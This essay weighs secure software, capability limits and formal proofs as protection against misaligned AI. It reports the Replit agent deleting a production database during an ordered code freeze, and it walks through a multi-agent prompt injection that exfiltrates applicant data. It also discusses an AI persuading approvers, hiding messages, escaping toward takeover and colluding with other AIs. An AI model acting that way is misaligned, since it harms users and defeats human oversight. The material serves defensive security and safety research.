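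CaMeL has a more serious weakness when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and ask a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user and sent the email.

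Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, this weakness exists in any such team with at least one untrusted source of data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents communicate through two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planner.

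The test used a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

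The last row is a reason for caution, because these attacks no longer work on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but stronger attacks might still succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every test with all label policies switched off, so the table measures only the separation of plans from data.

The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If that trend continues, the loss from this kind of security will shrink as models improve.

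### What developers actually use

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three popular tools for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the details of each request against a policy before carrying it out. This is the same problem that Hardy's compiler had with the billing file. If an agent is allowed to change the account that receives a shop's payments, an injected instruction can supply the attacker's account number, and the software will accept it because it is in the right format.

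Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this in LangChain with a mock payment system rather than a live service. Developers can add the missing check themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph by a different method.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each request with lists and spending limits that the operator sets and the model cannot change. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that could learn from its refusals. An early version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple size comparison fails to catch. ScopeGate's lists of approved values are closer to access control lists than to object-capabilities. Under Miller's approach, the agent would hold a reference that pays one merchant, so there would be no account number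 to replace.

### What stronger attackers change

An AI that finds and exploits flaws cheaply can attack small companies as well as large ones, so Miller and Duettmann expect that small companies will no longer be able to rely on attackers choosing bigger targets. If they are right about incentives, demand for secure foundations should grow, though perhaps only after a lot of damage.

The claim that a defence can be independent of the attacker's intelligence does not hold for ordinary software, because its security depends on defenders finding the flaws first, and a smarter attacker finds more of them. The seL4 proof covers every program that could run on the kernel, so within the proof's assumptions a smarter attacker has no advantage. Intelligence still helps an attacker exploit what the proof does not cover, such as faulty chips, timing signals, and specifications like the one that let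 the aircraft stray.

Most encryption has no such proof behind it. Its security depends on the belief that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and a more intelligent attacker might find a way to solve them. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer break RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of encryption. The American standards agency NIST issued replacements in August 2024, but these depend on similar unproved assumptions.

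The claim of independence therefore holds for a proved property of a kernel, as long as the proof's assumptions are true, but not for most encryption, which relies on the unproven assumption that nobody, human or machine, will find a much faster algorithm for breaking it. A few methods don't need that assumption. For example, three companies can add up their incident figures using random numbers that hide each figure from an attacker with any amount of intelligence or computing power, unless two of the companies collude. In practice, though, the companies would probably exchange the numbers using ordinary encryption, which does need the assumption.

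### Cheaper proofs

AI could also reduce the work needed for defence, because it can write machine-checked proofs. By 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had written them for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

seL4's proof took 11 person-years, but that need not be a barrier for the next kernel or file system if AI can do most of the labour. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program checks every step of the proof.

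Verifying software differs from solving an olympiad problem, which comes with an exact statement of what to prove. Someone verifying a file system has to write down what it should do, work out why the code does that, and often fix code that doesn't. Fisher and colleagues thought the difficulty of specifying a microkernel was one reason seL4 took so much more work than a verified compiler. AI could help draft specifications, but people would still have to judge whether a draft matches what they want, and the HACMS teams sometimes got that wrong.

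LionsOS would make a good test. Its parts are small, and the trusted modules in a demonstration payment terminal averaged 210 lines each. Heiser's group has already used automatic provers to verify a fast network driver, after adding some annotations by hand. In April 2025 he gave the group three years to prove the whole system secure, and expected joining the separate proofs together to be the hardest part.

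## Would secure computers protect people from a misaligned AI?

Suppose AI makes proofs so easy to produce that every computer runs on a verified kernel with well-built software on top. Foresight Institute's chapter on AI starts from a similar supposition and argues that this would not be enough. A misaligned AI could still misuse access that somebody gave it, or persuade people to give it more. It could do harm in the physical world, which proofs about software don't cover. It could also follow every rule and still leave people with no bargaining power.

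### Harm within the rules

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent had valid credentials that allowed it to write to the database, so it did not need to break in. Its later explanation, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a plausible confession for almost anything.

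Jelmer Snoeck, in *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective* (2026), argues that people draw the wrong lesson when they say an agent had too much power. He separates the objective (what the user asked for) from the intent (what the agent has decided to do at a given step). In ordinary software neither changes much, so checking once what the program may do is enough. An agent forms a new intent at every step, and a permission check cannot show whether that intent still serves the objective.

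Snoeck makes a general point about the access tokens that companies issue to software. He isn't criticizing Miller and Duettmann, but the point applies to them too. A reference to a database works just as well for an agent that has misunderstood its task or intends to do a different one.

The best reply is that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat. With object-capabilities, he could have given the agent access to the database through a forwarder, then switched the forwarder off when the freeze began. An agent that writes code can usually work on a copy of the database. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones, an application of the principle of least authority. If an agent has to add records to the live database, its reference can let it add records but not delete them,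 and the backups can be kept somewhere the agent has no reference to.

Snoeck accepts that the permissions were too broad, but he rightly says that some jobs need broad ones. An agent that can set a shop's prices can also set bad ones. This matters more with a misaligned AI than with a confused one, because a misaligned AI might behave well for months until somebody trusts it with something valuable.

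Miller and Duettmann never claimed that access limits were enough, and they also propose other methods, such as rewards and monitoring. The Foresight chapter gives a reason to expect these other methods to work less well when the agent is an AI. No contract covers every situation, so people fill the gaps with custom, shame and the threat of not hiring someone again. This works partly because people are bad at hiding their motives. The chapter calls the prospect of agents with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening", because so much of civilisation's stability depends on people's limited ability to deceive.

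People also monitor agents less closely as the agents become more useful. According to Snoeck, the user of a personal assistant notices within seconds if it goes off course. An agent that acts for a whole team under a standing policy can go off course without anyone reviewing a particular action, and nobody watches a fully autonomous agent. Least authority still limits the damage in all three cases, but within that limit, people depend on the agent having good goals or on somebody catching it.

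### Persuading the people in charge

The AI in Toby Ord's takeover scenario pays its human helpers with stolen money. Secure computers would prevent the theft, but they would not stop an AI from earning money legally and hiring the same helpers, or from persuading an administrator to hand over an object reference. Miller and Duettmann accept that an attacker can trick people into misusing their permissions. Peterson and colleagues called it implausible that a confined AI would talk its way out, but that is an opinion about people, and no theorem about software supports it.

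An organisation can apply least authority to its staff as well as its programs. Nobody can talk a clerk into deleting backups that the clerk cannot reach. For the most dangerous actions, the organisation can require several people to approve. If an AI has a probability p of persuading any one of them, and n people decide independently, its chance of persuading them all is

pⁿ

If an AI must manipulate three independent approvers and has a 10% chance of success with each, it gets all three approvals one time in a thousand. If its chance with each is 90%, it gets them 73% of the time. Requiring three approvals therefore works very well against a poor manipulator but gives little protection against a very skilled one. Real approvers are also not independent, because they talk to one another and may all read a briefing that the same AI wrote.

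A kernel can be secure regardless of how intelligent the attacker is, but the attacker's intelligence matters again if a person, such as an administrator, can open the boundary.

Secure computers would still take away the AI's fastest route. Breaking into one more machine with a working exploit takes almost no effort, and nobody may notice. Persuading one more person takes another conversation, and some people will report it. This difference matters less for an AI than for a human criminal, because an AI can hold a great many conversations at once. But an AI that has to recruit people individually gives its opponents more chances to notice than one that takes over millions of computers overnight.

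### What a proof can cover

Some researchers expect far more from proofs than Miller and Duettmann do. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a scheme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model.

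Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), criticises both papers but does not discuss Miller and Duettmann. His main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

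Safety proofs are even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for DNA-synthesis machines that come with proofs of safety. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.

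A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Dickson's essay objected that nobody had proposed what he was attacking. The commenter pointed out that proving a machine cannot make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a body, and neither does proving that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. This correction is fair, but the narrower proof also guarantees less, because a machine proven not to make any sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that nobody has listed.

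Learned models are also hard to verify. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the result would no longer describe the real model. The talk also argues that a proof based on a model of the world only moves the difficulty to showing that that model matches the world.

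Tegmark has tried to get around this. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes training a network to add numbers, extracting the learned algorithm as Python code, and proving that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. Addition has an exact definition, but nobody has written one for "wants what its users want". In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that some of these barriers are fundamental, and that even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

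Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments on the essay that engineers do not need to verify every possible program, because they can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. He aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, rather than to prove that an AI's goals are good. Another commenter said this distinction matters because a programmer can specify a program's intended behaviour and so prove that it resists attack. Proving that the program will never harm anything else would require a description of everything else, including the undiscovered bugs in some old database server elsewhere on the internet.

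Miller and Duettmann need proofs that their own systems resist attack, so most of Dickson's argument does not apply to them, but it does limit how much those proofs can achieve. The Foresight chapter says that computer security should be the main concern as long as AIs have no physical machinery, and that AIs with such machinery must keep one another in check. A proof about a kernel cannot show whether those checks will work. One of Omohundro's questioners imagined an AI building its own factories underground or in space, outside any infrastructure that people had secured. Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. In his long-term designs, every AI would run on a single proven infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with Miller and Duettmann's distrust of central control.

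The largest publicly funded test of this approach has moved towards computer security. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof.

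In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme now aims to have many AI agents write software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose signals once had their own wires but increasingly travel over the open internet. ARIA wants to fund projects that build verified components and projects that attack them, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Applications for cybersecurity work were still open in September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Kathleen Fisher, who led the HACMS programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

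Because software checks the proofs, Ammann expects that people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully. Part of the programme aims to help them do this.

Dalrymple also describes how to use a very intelligent AI that nobody trusts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he compares such an AI to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. He would give it only problems with a single correct answer. If many answers satisfied the specification, the AI could pick one that helps it, perhaps by hiding a message in it, but with only one correct answer it can choose only whether to give it. This applies the principle of least authority about as far as possible, and it deals with the harm that Snoeck describes. However, Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5–12% of GDP, so the restriction would exclude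 most of what people want from AI.

### Fair trade on bad terms

Miller and Duettmann's book relies on voluntary exchange. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), written mostly in response to the book, criticizes it as very optimistic about how cooperative AIs will be.

The book relies on the principle of comparative advantage, which is correct but implies only that trade is better than no trade. For example, suppose a woman and an AI can each produce meals or written reports. She has no farmland and can grow very little on her balcony. She needs two meals a day, and before the AI arrived she earned five by selling one report to other people.

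| Producer | Meals per day, if it makes only meals | Reports per day, if it makes only reports | Meals given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The AI gives up one meal for every report it writes, so it gains by buying a report for anything less. The woman gives up half a meal for every report she writes, so she gains by selling one for anything more. If they agree on 0.8 meals, she gets 0.8 meals a day instead of 0.5, and the AI saves 0.2 meals. Both are better off than without the trade, but she is still starving. Even at one meal per report, the highest price the AI would accept, she would earn only half of what she needs.

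Her daily wage in meals cannot exceed

r × c

where r is the number of reports she writes in a day and c is the number of meals the AI gives up to write one. If the AI becomes twice as fast at writing and no faster at producing food, c halves and so does the limit on her wage. If it improves faster at producing food, c rises and she does better. Much therefore depends on whether land and energy become plentiful, or whether AIs bid for them too.

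If the woman owned enough land to feed herself, that property would protect her, because she could refuse any trade that would leave her hungry. The 2017 paper's plan to give everyone a share of the resources of space was therefore a stronger answer to this problem than the book's appeal to comparative advantage.

Property is only as safe as the institutions that enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Ammann and others, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if no AI attacks anyone or breaks a law. The argument is general, but it undercuts Miller and Duettmann's picture of civilisation as a superintelligence already aligned with human interests, because if that alignment depends on needing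 people, it may not last once AIs have replaced them.

AIs might also work together against people. The Foresight chapter describes agents that read each other's source code and prove how the other will behave, which could let them cooperate where people would not dare to. People cannot publish their own source code, and the chapter warns that AIs might out-cooperate them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a world with many superintelligences would naturally settle into them cooperating with each other and leaving humanity out.

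Yudkowsky and Miller debated their disagreements for four hours in September 2025, and Foresight published the debate as *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*. According to the outline in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, they spent more than half an hour on coalitions, human exclusion and bargaining power. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. Miller considers a single dominant AI the greatest danger and thinks a pause would make one more likely.

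In reply to the worry about collusion, Miller and Duettmann say they expect AIs to have many different aims, so each would be small and would gain from rules that protect it from the others. But they concede that voluntary cooperation could break down if one party grew nearly as big as the rest of the world, and a coalition of AIs that can hold its members to their agreements would be such a party.

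They also suggest that people could use their own AI agents. Alice's agent might promise to release her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob could inspect its code to confirm that it will. This could give people some of the AIs' ability to make binding promises. However, it helps Alice only if the agent really works for her, and she may not be able to tell whether it does. Dalrymple's current plan depends on the same thing. He expects some AIs to go rogue and hopes that a larger number of aligned AIs, able to prove things to each other, will form a coalition against them.

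This is the most serious of the four objections because it undermines the book's claim that secure exchange would make it unnecessary to solve alignment first. To protect their interests in that exchange, people would need AIs that reliably act on their behalf, and building such AIs means solving the alignment problem.

### A narrower case for security

Critics and advocates disagree less about the more modest claim that security is worth having alongside alignment research. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One of Omohundro's sceptical questioners called his plan to protect infrastructure a potentially useful supplement to alignment. Ammann, an advocate, writes that how much AI can help people produce proofs still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

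Protecting model weights is the clearest benefit. Someone who steals them can run the model without any of its developer's restrictions, and an AI that copies its own weights to an outside machine has taken the first step in Ord's scenario. Tighter access controls also limit accidents like the one in which Lemkin lost his database, whatever the agent's goals.

Security can also give developers time to find out whether a model is aligned, because they can train and test it on machines with no internet connection. Isolating the model becomes much harder once customers want it to read their email and change their databases.
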